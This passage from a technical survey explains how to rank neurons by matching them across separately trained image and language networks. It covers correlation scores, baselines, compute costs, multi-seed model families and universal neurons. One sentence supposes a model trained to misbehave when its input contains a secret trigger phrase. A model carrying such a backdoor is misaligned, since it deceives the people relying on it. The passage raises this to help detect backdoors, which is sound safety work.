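| CLIP-ResNet50 | Match images with captions | WebImageText |
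| BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL | Generate images | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 (two versions) | Generate images | LSUN cats or horses |

Each unit in these networks outputs a map, with one activation for each position in the image. The matching procedure has five steps:

1. Generate 1,600 images with one of the generators, and feed them to a network that takes images as input.
2. Resize the maps of the two units being compared to the same dimensions.
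3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the units over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
5. To link several networks, keep the generator units that have a match in every one of them, and group generator units that duplicate each other.

The procedure typically found about 50 shared concepts for a set of images. For pictures of tench, a fish often shown in ImageNet held by an angler, these included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and also contours, shading and skin tone. Dravid and colleagues could find these because their method, unlike network dissection, needs no labelled regions. They also used the matched units to edit images. For example, they removed the beer from a glass in an image by lowering one unit's target activations and searching for a generator input that produced them.

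These matches are unlikely to come from a quirk of one architecture or task. The training data varied less than the architectures and tasks, since six of the nine trained networks learned from ImageNet. Step 4 also sets no minimum correlation, so a pair with only a modest correlation can qualify if nothing else matches better. Two very different networks can also make the same mistake. For example, in a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, a StyleGAN-XL unit and its DINO counterpart both responded where the tongue would normally be. Dravid and colleagues suggest that both units may rely on what usually surrounds a tongue.

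The method cannot compare two generators directly, because it is hard to make them produce the same image. It also failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Dravid and colleagues speculate that the noisy image at each step determines the result more than any single unit does.

### Thirty autoencoders for source code

Correlation between networks worked poorly in a study of computer code by Saletta and Ferretti (2021), *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*. They represented each Java method, a named block of code, as a list of 300 numbers derived from its syntax. They then trained 30 autoencoders to reproduce these lists, using identical settings but a different random sample for each autoencoder. They scored each neuron by its strongest absolute correlation with any neuron in another autoencoder.

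Most neurons scored either 0 or more than 0.8, and the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Saletta and Ferretti attribute the high scores partly to neurons that were never or almost never active, and they judged the method unsuitable for their networks. If two neurons output 0 on every input except the same one, the correlation formula gives exactly 1. If a neuron outputs 0 on every input, the formula divides 0 by 0 and the result depends on the software. A researcher can avoid both cases by first discarding neurons that are active on too few inputs.

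The task may also have contributed. Reproducing a list of numbers, like copying English, does less to make networks share concepts than translating or classifying.

### Choosing the inputs

A search can only find concepts that occur in the inputs. If a generator draws only cats, comparing networks on its images will not reveal a neuron for bicycles. Finding rare concepts requires large samples. Suppose a concept occurs once in every 100,000 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. A sample of 10,000 tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing it. The 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used would contain it about 1,000 times.

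Even in a large sample, two neurons can be highly correlated when only one of them responds to a rare concept. Suppose neuron A outputs 1 on a concept that makes up 1% of tokens and on an unrelated one that makes up 0.01%, and outputs 0 elsewhere. Neuron B outputs 1 only on the common concept. Their correlation is 0.995, so they look like excellent counterparts even though B doesn't respond to the rare concept. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility for neurons that look like duplicates within one network. A precaution is to sample separately from many kinds of text, such as code, legal documents and poetry, and compute the correlations for each kind. This requires listing the kinds of text but not the concepts.

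Separately trained networks may also agree less on rare concepts. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares five seeds of each of five small models and reports that predictions converge across seeds faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones. This finding is about outputs, but neurons for rare concepts may well match less closely across networks for the same reason.

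The networks must also divide the inputs the same way. Language models from different families often split text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up one to one. Gurnee and colleagues name this as an obstacle to comparing families. One solution is to compare activations only at the ends of whole words, but this misses neurons that respond to parts of words.

### The cost of comparing every pair

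The number of correlations grows with the square of the number of neurons. GPT2-medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in total. For one pair of such networks, the cost depends on which layers are compared:

| Comparison | Pairs of neurons | Memory at 4 bytes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer with every layer | 98,304² ≈ 9.7 billion | 39 GB |
| Each layer with the same and adjacent layers | 70 × 4,096² ≈ 1.2 billion | 4.7 GB |
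| Each layer with the same layer only | 24 × 4,096² ≈ 400 million | 1.6 GB |

Storing the activations themselves would take far more space. For 100 million tokens, one network's activations fill about 39 terabytes. There is no need to keep them, because the correlation can be rewritten in terms of running totals over n tokens:

r = (nΣab − ΣaΣb) / √( (nΣa² − (Σa)²) × (nΣb² − (Σb)²) )

Only Σab needs a separate total for every pair of neurons. Updating these totals takes one multiplication and one addition per pair and token, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations for the full comparison. That is roughly 14 times the work of running the text through both networks, and would take a little over five hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Comparing each layer only with the same layer in the other network would take about 13 minutes.

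Gurnee and colleagues compared all layers and found that a neuron's best counterpart tends to lie at a similar depth. They suggest comparing only adjacent layers in larger models. For example, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* has 6.7 billion parameters (learned weights) and 33 layers of 13,312 neurons each. Comparing all layers of two networks this size would need about 770 GB, while comparing each layer only with the same layer in the other network would need 23 GB. This shortcut relies on the networks having similar depths and would miss a concept that they compute at different stages.

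### Public models with several seeds

Few researchers can afford to train many language models, so most comparisons depend on public ones. Developers usually train a large model only once. According to *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of models for research, training 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million, so the original release had one copy of each model. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, later added nine seeds at each of five small sizes. By late 2026, the main public families with several seeds were:

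| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Seeds per size |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | One size, BERT-base | 25 |
| GPT-2 replications | 124 million and 355 million | 5 |
| Pythia | Five sizes, 14 million to 410 million | 10 |
| DataDecide | Fourteen sizes, 4 million to 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 training corpora |
| Delphi | Eleven sizes, 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 |

Delphi, released in 2026, made such comparisons possible for much larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but its developers had not released them. For still larger models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to pair related releases. The models in their largest pair, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, have 671 billion parameters each but share their early training, so neurons that match between them may come from that shared training.

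*DataDecide* (2025) is especially useful for detecting quirks of the data, because its training text varies by design. A researcher could compare three seeds trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with three trained on Dolma, which also contains books and code. A neuron with counterparts in the other C4 networks but in none of the Dolma networks probably reflects something particular to C4. But the researcher should check how far each model has trained, because the last released versions of the 750-million-parameter models stop at about 41% of their planned training, according to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026).

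Some training runs also go wrong. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), only five of eight seeds converged with the same training recipe. The failed networks could look deceptively easy to interpret, so the study used prediction quality to separate them out before measuring interpretability. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters. A neuron comparison should also exclude failed networks, since they may lack counterparts for concepts that every successful network has learned.

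### Concepts that only one network learned

A neuron for a concept that only one network learned will rank low, however carefully a researcher chooses the networks. It has no counterpart in the other networks, so it looks the same as a neuron that encodes nothing, even if its own network relies on it heavily. Ablating the top-ranked neurons will not reveal the mistake, because this neuron is not among them.

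Such concepts can arise by chance, as with the different frequencies in the modular addition networks, or because one network was trained on data that the others were not. They can also arise because one network is better than the rest. If a researcher compares a strong model with four weak ones, the concepts that make it strong may be the ones the weak models lack. Planted faults are a particular concern for safety research. If someone has trained one model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, a neuron that detects the phrase will probably have no counterpart in clean models.

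Separately trained models differ enough for this to be a realistic problem. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how Pythia models of the same size, trained with different random seeds, answered multiple-choice science questions. At the end of training, agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models may disagree for reasons other than missing concepts, but they don't all solve the task in the same way.

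Adding networks helps if the concept is uncommon but not unique. Suppose each network has a 20% chance of learning it. A neuron for the concept then has a counterpart in at least one of four other networks with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and in at least one of nine with probability 87%. The extra networks help only if a single good counterpart is enough to raise a neuron's rank. For a unique concept, a researcher needs a ranking based on one network, or a method for finding differences between networks directly, such as training a shared dictionary of directions on two models.

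## Ranking neurons by how well they match neurons in other networks

Once several networks have processed the same inputs, each neuron has thousands of correlations, one with every neuron in every other network, and ranking the neurons requires reducing these to a single score for each. The published scores differ mainly in whether a good match in one other network is enough, and in whether the match must be a single neuron or can be a combination of several. These choices can change which of two neurons ranks higher.

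### Four image networks

The idea of matching neurons across networks goes back to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, closely following the 2012 AlexNet design and varying only the random initial weights. The four networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. To find out whether they had also learned the same neurons, Li and colleagues recorded activations over ImageNet's validation images and correlated every neuron with every neuron in the same layer of another network.

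Li and colleagues paired neurons in two ways. Best-match pairing gives each neuron in one network its most correlated neuron in the other, so several neurons can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once and chooses the pairs that maximize the total correlation. For most first-layer neurons, especially those with high correlations, both methods chose the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six face neurons and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

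Best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts and others had none. The share without a good counterpart depended heavily on the layer:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | No match with a correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Agreement was best in the first layer, probably because edges and colours are useful for almost any task with photographs. The theorems about linear encodings don't explain this difference between layers.

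Pearson correlation misses some nonlinear relations, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about another's, whether or not the relation is linear. Seven of the eight best-matched first-layer pairs stayed the same.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In the first layer, using an average of 4.7 neurons gave a prediction error of 0.235. The error was 0.170 with all 96 neurons and about 0.5 under the strongest penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons did nearly as well as all 256. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without a penalty, for reasons they did not fully understand.

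They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks often span the same subspace, meaning that weighted sums of one group's activations can reproduce the other's, and vice versa. The individual neurons still differ, as in the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation. The early layers seemed to contain both such groups and neurons that matched one to one.

### Maximum and minimum correlation

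Anthony Bau and colleagues turned this kind of matching into rankings for their translation networks. Two of their scores use only single neurons. For neuron i,

maximum correlation = max over m of ( max over j of |r(i, j)| )
minimum correlation = min over m of ( max over j of |r(i, j)| )

Here m runs over the other networks, j runs over the neurons of network m, and r is the Pearson correlation. Both scores use the neuron's strongest correlation with any neuron in each of the other networks. Maximum correlation takes the strongest of these values, and minimum correlation takes the weakest.

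Suppose neuron a1's best match has a correlation of 0.90 in one other network and 0.40 in a second, while neuron a2's best matches have correlations of 0.70 and 0.65. Ranking by maximum correlation puts a1 first (0.90 to 0.70), but ranking by minimum correlation puts a2 first (0.65 to 0.40).

Maximum correlation favours properties that at least two networks encode strongly, so it can find a concept that only some networks learn. However, a single coincidence can also put a neuron near the top. If two networks happened to train on the same unusual documents, neurons for those documents would score well even if no other network had them. Minimum correlation favours properties that every network encodes, so a single poor network can sharply lower a neuron's score. The tense neuron from the English–Arabic network has a maximum correlation of 0.69, but its minimum correlation is 0.03 if the comparison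 includes the three networks that only copy English.

Adding networks can only raise the maximum and lower the minimum, so scores from comparisons with different numbers of networks aren't directly comparable. Whether to use the maximum or the minimum matters less when networks differ only in their seed. In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's maximum and minimum across four other seeds differed by only 0.049 on average.

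Dalvi and colleagues used maximum correlation without the absolute value in the formulas, so their score would miss a counterpart with the opposite sign, such as neuron B in the parentheses example. In a recurrent network, the sign is largely a matter of convention, because reversing both a neuron's output and the weights applied to it doesn't change what the network computes. In GPT-2's MLP blocks, however, the activation function never goes below about −0.17 but has no upper limit, so high and low activations aren't interchangeable. This is a good reason to keep the sign for these neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues do.

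### Regression from all neurons of another network

A network may encode a property clearly but spread it over several neurons. Bau and colleagues therefore also predicted each neuron from all the neurons of another network. If a is the neuron's activation and b₁, b₂ and so on are the activations in the other network, the score is the mean squared error of the best linear prediction:

error = min over c and w of the average of (a − c − Σ wⱼbⱼ)²

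The neuron with the smallest error ranks first. Suppose that neuron a3 is half the sum of four neurons in another network, which are independent and each have variance 1:

a3 = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)/2

This neuron has a variance of 4 × ¼ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the four. It ranks well below a2 on both single-neuron scores, but regression predicts it with an error of 0. If a1 also has variance 1, predicting it from its best counterpart alone would leave an error of 1 − 0.90² = 0.19.

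Regression therefore shows whether another network contains the same information, but not whether either network has a concept neuron. In the 45-degree example, it predicts all four neurons perfectly, although only one network has a neuron for each concept. In a late layer where the linear theorem holds, nearly every neuron could score well.

The raw error is also misleading when neurons have different variances, because it equals the neuron's variance multiplied by the fraction of variance that the prediction misses. A neuron with variance 0.01 has an error of only 0.01 even if the other network predicts none of its variance. A neuron with variance 1 has an error of 0.05 when the prediction captures 95% of its variance, so it ranks below the first neuron despite being predicted far better. Dividing the error by the variance fixes this, as does scaling every neuron to the same variance beforehand.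 Li and colleagues scaled the neurons, and noted that otherwise the most active channels would dominate the fit. A researcher should also measure the error on inputs that the regression did not use, because 500 weights can fit a few hundred words perfectly by chance.

### SVCCA, which ranks directions

Bau and colleagues' fourth method was singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It abandons single neurons in both networks and works in three steps:

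1. Find the directions in which each network's activations vary most, and keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variance.
2. Find the weighted sum in each network that gives the highest correlation between the two, then repeat with new sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. Rank the resulting directions by their correlations.

The top correlation is

ρ₁ = max over u and v of r(u·a, v·b),

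where a and b are the two networks' lists of activations after the first step, and u and v are lists of weights. In the 45-degree example, no neuron has a correlation above 0.71 with a neuron in the other network, but SVCCA finds two directions with a correlation of 1.

SVCCA outputs a list of directions, so it doesn't identify which neurons to inspect. After the first step, how much a direction varies doesn't affect its rank, so a minor shared signal can rank above a major one. Small samples also produce perfect correlations between unrelated networks. If each network keeps 500 directions, any sample of fewer than 1,000 words produces at least one, because there are more adjustable weights than words to constrain them.

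### What the four scores found in one translation network

Bau and colleagues examined the ten top-ranked neurons or directions from one English–Spanish network under each method. They measured how much of the variation in activation depended on a word's position in the sentence and how much on which word it was. Counting their results gives a clear contrast:

| Ranking | Position explains over 60% | Word identity explains over 50% | Neither |
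|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum correlation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum correlation | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Regression | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Position is simple enough for a few neurons to encode, and every network needs it, so position neurons dominate the ranking by minimum correlation. Bau and colleagues suggest that information about the current word is spread over many neurons, which would explain why the methods that combine neurons find it.

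The four neurons in the last column are the most interesting for finding unlisted concepts, since neither simple property accounts for them. Only maximum correlation put such neurons in its top ten. It also ranked neurons for text inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets higher than the other methods did. In the 15 networks that translate, the best such neuron had a median rank of 11 out of 500, compared with 47 by regression and 59 by minimum correlation. Two of these networks had no neuron dedicated to such text, which would lower the minimum correlation of the parentheses neurons in the others.

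These counts come from one architecture and one corpus, and the table covers only one network. Still, they show that rankings computed from the same activations can lead a researcher to examine quite different neurons.

### Why a high correlation needs a baseline

A neuron's correlation of 0.6 with a neuron in another network may be no higher than its best correlation with random mixtures of that network's neurons. Suppose that two layers vary equally in the same d dimensions and in no others. If one neuron from the first layer is compared with 4,096 random mixtures of the second layer's neurons, the best correlation will typically be about 0.06 if d is 4,096, about 0.35 if d is 100, and almost 0.9 if d is 10.

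Training can lower the raw correlations between matched neurons. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, matched the neurons of image networks and found that two untrained networks usually matched better than two trained ones, except when the networks were very narrow. Untrained networks may match better because their activations vary in only a few dimensions, such as overall brightness.

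Brown and colleagues took their result as evidence against the idea that networks converge on the same neurons. But they also found that a network can depend on its own particular neurons, even if other networks have different ones. When they randomly rotated an early layer, froze it and retrained the later layers, accuracy fell about as far as if the early layers had never been trained.

Gurnee and colleagues handle shared structure by subtracting a baseline. They multiply the activations of each layer in the other network by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which is approximately a rotation. This produces as many random mixtures as there are neurons and keeps nearly all the information, but no mixture corresponds to a particular neuron. They then compute

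excess correlation = average over m of [ max over j of r(i, j) − max over k of r(i, k) ]

where j runs over the neurons of network m and k runs over the random mixtures of its layers. Shuffling the inputs would be a weaker baseline, because it destroys the shared information as well as the match between neurons.

With a baseline of 0.15 in both networks, and assuming that a3 is the same kind of mixture in each of them, the three example neurons score as follows:

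| Neuron | Best correlations | Maximum | Minimum | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| a2 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| a3 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A threshold of "above 0.5" keeps only a2. It excludes a1, which scores only 0.025 lower, although a1 has a far better counterpart in one network. The average hides such imbalances, so it helps to keep the individual correlations alongside the score.

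When every neuron has the same baseline, subtracting it changes which neurons pass the threshold but not their order. In practice, subtracting the baseline probably favours neurons that are rarely active. A random mixture adds up thousands of neurons, so its activations should roughly follow a bell curve. A neuron that outputs 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest cannot have a correlation above 0.27 with any variable that follows a bell curve. Its baseline is therefore low, and its excess is higher than that of a frequently active neuron with equally good counterparts. This may partly explain Gurnee and colleagues' finding that universal neurons tend to be active on relatively few tokens.

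### Do neurons match better than random mixtures?

Several studies have used rotations to test whether separately trained networks share individual neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that, across image networks that differ only in their seed, the original coordinates match significantly better than randomly rotated ones, and the match gets gradually worse as the rotation increases. This disagrees with Brown and colleagues' conclusion, but the two results are compatible, because trained neurons can match better than mixtures of themselves and still match less well than the neurons of untrained networks.

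The most recent test on language models, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), studies the residual stream, the running total that skip connections carry from block to block. This case is harder because no nonlinear function acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time, so there is little reason to expect them to be special. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Scrambling the coordinates and building the reverse operation into the next weights would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

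De Varda and colleagues used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with twelve other models from six families. A coordinate's best match had an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference of 0.021 is small but was positive for all twelve pairs. When they separately compared Pythia models trained from different seeds, the difference averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end, so the difference is mostly learned. The best rotation they could find gave a much better match than the original coordinates.

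These averages cover all coordinates, so a minority could still match very well. But they suggest searching for concept neurons in the hidden units of the MLP blocks instead.

De Varda and colleagues also took two precautions that apply to any correlation score. They chose each match on one part of the data and measured its correlation on another. This matters most when there are few inputs. With 627 independent inputs, the best of 768 unrelated coordinates has a correlation of about 0.13 by chance, but with millions of tokens the chance correlation is close to zero. They also excluded the first token of each sentence, because its activations were orders of magnitude larger than the others and inflated the results. For example, if two unrelated neurons with variance 1 both jump to 100 on one token in a thousand, their correlation rises from about 0 to 0.91.

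### The share of universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied excess correlation to five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their seed. They computed correlations over 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. In the model they used as a reference, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. They acknowledge that no principle fixes this threshold. They repeated the measurement on two smaller models:

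| Model | Neurons | Share above 0.5 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

GPT2-small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons, but the share of universal neurons is more than three times as high in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues call GPT2-small an outlier and speculate that universal neurons may become rarer in larger models. Three models from two families are not enough to tell whether this is true, since the share differs as much between families as between sizes.

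Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on five GPT2-small models with 5 million tokens. They varied the threshold and looked at three stages of training, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the full run:

| Training steps | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
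| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly halves or doubles the share of neurons that count as universal, so a statement such as "5% of neurons are universal" means little without the threshold. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training remained so at the next, so the ranking doesn't depend much on exactly when training stops.

The share of neurons above 0.5 is somewhat higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%. One likely reason is that Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately instead of averaging across models first. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 in two other models averages 0.45, which is below the threshold, but it counts as universal in one of the two pairs. Scoring each pair separately tends to raise the share because far more neurons lie just below the threshold than just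 above it.

### Measurements up to 30 billion parameters

The largest comparison so far is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which matched neurons between language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The largest have around two million neurons each, and comparing all their neurons over 10 million tokens would take on the order of a week on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. To save memory, Dravid and colleagues processed the correlations in blocks and kept only each neuron's best matches.

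They also compare model families that split text into different tokens. They divide the text only where both models have a token boundary, and average each neuron's activations over the tokens in each resulting unit. If one model reads "over" and "cook" while the other reads "ov" and "ercook", the whole word becomes one unit. This lets them use all the text, although it blurs the activations of neurons that respond to part of a word.

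They count a pair of neurons as a match if each is the other's best match, a stricter version of the rule in the 2023 Rosetta Neurons study. If six near-duplicate neurons in one network all have the same best match in another, at most one of them can be that neuron's best match in return, so the number of matches is closer to the number of concepts.

Mutual matching also needs a baseline. If the correlations between two networks with N neurons each were independent random numbers, about N/2 pairs would be mutual matches by chance. A pair is a mutual match if its correlation is the largest of the 2N − 1 that involve either neuron. This has probability 1/(2N − 1), and there are N² pairs. Real correlations are far from independent, and the chance level is much lower. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one model, they found only about 20 to 100 matches.

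Their cleanest measurement compares pairs of Pythia models that differ in their seed:

| Size, in parameters | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

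Larger models have more matches, but the matches make up a smaller share of their neurons, which partly confirms Gurnee and colleagues' speculation about universal neurons. Across the families, the number of matches is roughly proportional to N raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, where N is the number of neurons, so a model with ten times as many neurons has about three to five times as many matches.

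The 8.6% for Pythia-160M is almost seven times the 1.26% that Gurnee and colleagues reported for the same architecture. The figures are compatible because a mutual match can have any correlation, as long as it is higher than the alternatives. The number of matches isn't a simple measure of how much a model has learned. The 410-million-parameter models had 9,770 matches after 1,000 training steps and only 3,787 after 10,000.

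Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share with a simple model of limited capacity. They rank concepts by how much each helps to reduce the network's error, and assume that the concept of rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. For each concept, s_r is the variance it contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else. The network then solves

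maximise Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a very mixed neuron helps more than perfecting one that is already clean. The solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for concepts ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest.

Because the total is limited, r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). The number of concepts clean enough to produce a match grows at the same rate, which is slower than N. The remaining concepts share neurons in ways that differ between networks.

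The measured powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between 1.4 and 2. Nobody has measured β independently, so these values don't test the model. A better test is its prediction that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow while the rest do not, and several indirect measures of selectivity agreed with it. Matched neurons in larger Pythia models also responded more often to code and mathematics, so comparing larger models may reveal more specialised concepts.

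### Choosing a score

The best score depends on what a researcher wants to know:

| Purpose | Score |
|---|---|
| Find candidates for unlisted concepts, including those that only some networks learn | Maximum correlation |
| Find properties that every network encodes | Minimum correlation |
| Test whether neurons match better than shared information alone would predict, or report a share of universal neurons | Excess correlation, with the threshold stated |
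| Count matches in models of different sizes or families | Mutual best match, with a shuffled baseline |
| Check whether another network holds a neuron's information in any linear form | Regression error divided by variance, on new inputs |
| Compare the information in two whole layers | SVCCA |

For a first search, maximum correlation is a sensible choice if the networks differ in task or data, because a concept may be useful in only a few of them. Excess correlation suits networks that differ only in their seed, because each had the same opportunity to learn the concept. The top of either list may contain many near-duplicates, like the 105 GPT-2 neurons for the beginning of a text, so grouping neurons with similar activations before inspecting them saves time.

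Most of the computation goes into the correlations, which all the single-neuron scores can share, so it is worth calculating several scores and looking at where they disagree. A neuron with a high maximum and a low minimum may encode something that only certain tasks or datasets require. If a neuron has no good single counterpart but regression predicts it well, the other network probably spreads the same information over several neurons.

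## Ranking neurons when only one network is available

A researcher often has no second network to compare, or none that learned the concept in question. Several rankings need only one network and no labels. They use the distribution of a neuron's activations, its weights, or the similarity among the inputs that activate it most. These rankings are indirect because they measure traits that concept neurons tend to have.

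### The shape of a neuron's activations

Most concepts are absent from most inputs. A neuron that tracks one concept should therefore be off nearly all the time and occasionally very active. A neuron that adds up many small, unrelated signals should have activations that roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Two statistics separate these shapes. If a neuron's activation a has mean μ and standard deviation σ,

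skew = average of (a − μ)³ / σ³
kurtosis = average of (a − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Skew is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the high side. Kurtosis is large when a few extreme values account for most of the variance. A Gaussian has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Take a neuron that outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. It deviates from the mean by 0.99 on 1% of inputs and by −0.01 on the other 99%, so

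skew = (0.01 × 0.99³ − 0.99 × 0.01³) / 0.0099^1.5 ≈ 9.8
kurtosis = (0.01 × 0.99⁴ + 0.99 × 0.01⁴) / 0.0099² ≈ 98

Gurnee and colleagues found this contrast in three language models. Their universal neurons, those with an excess correlation above 0.5, had very high skew and kurtosis for their layer. The other neurons usually had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3. They measured each neuron before its nonlinear function, which is sensible because the function changes the shape of the distribution. For example, the common ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which raises the skew of a Gaussian to 1.6 and its kurtosis to 5.4.

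Repeating the calculation for other frequencies reveals a weakness:

| Share of inputs where the neuron outputs 1 | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 998 |

Ranking neurons by kurtosis largely ranks them by rarity, because the kurtosis of a rare event is roughly 1 divided by its frequency. A neuron that is active on one token in a million has a kurtosis of about a million, even if that token is a corrupted character. A neuron that perfectly tracks a concept present in half of all inputs has a lower kurtosis than Gaussian noise, so it would rank near the bottom. Requiring a minimum number of active inputs helps, as does comparing neurons that are active about equally often.

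These statistics also don't depend on what the active inputs have in common. A neuron that outputs 1 on legal text (0.5% of inputs) and on recipes (another 0.5%) has the same skew and kurtosis as the neuron in the example.

A neuron whose activations have a Gaussian distribution may still encode concepts, and a ranking by distribution shape would miss it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined strongly activated neurons in a Llama model and found bell-shaped activation distributions, with a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 4 on film reviews. Different concepts occupied different parts of a neuron's activation range, with limited overlap.

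Tests with people also suggest that sparse activation alone is weak evidence of a clear concept. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants saw images that strongly or weakly activate a unit, then judged which of two new images activates it more. A unit's interpretability score was based on how often they were right. The study compared these scores with how much of a unit's activation map is zero on average and with the number of images on which the whole map is zero. Neither measure of sparsity was strongly related to interpretability. This doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result, which concerns counterparts in other networks.

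### Bias and weight norm

Some signals come from the weights, so they don't require running the network. Before applying its nonlinear function, a neuron computes w·x + b, where x is the layer's input, w is the neuron's list of input weights and b is a constant called the bias. A large negative bias keeps the neuron off unless x closely matches w. Universal neurons typically have such a bias, which helps explain why they are active on few tokens. However, *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) points out that not every model has bias terms.

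Neurons in any single model can be ranked by the size of their weights. Weight decay penalises large weights throughout training, so they should persist only if they reduce the model's error by enough to offset the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues measured this penalty as the sum of a neuron's squared input and output weights, and found that it tends to be high for universal neurons. When they searched GPT2-medium for the neurons with the largest weights, most were uninteresting, typically responding to the marker at the beginning of a text. The neuron with the 15th largest weights was puzzling because it was in the final layer but had almost no direct effect on the scores of the possible next tokens.

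### Entropy neurons

The puzzling neuron acts through a step called layer normalisation. Just before a language model scores the next token, it divides its final list of numbers, the residual stream, by their standard deviation. The neuron adds a large amount to the stream in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the token scores. This increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the rest of the stream and therefore all the token scores.

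Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.44 to 0.83, so Gurnee and colleagues called this an entropy neuron. They also found a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy.

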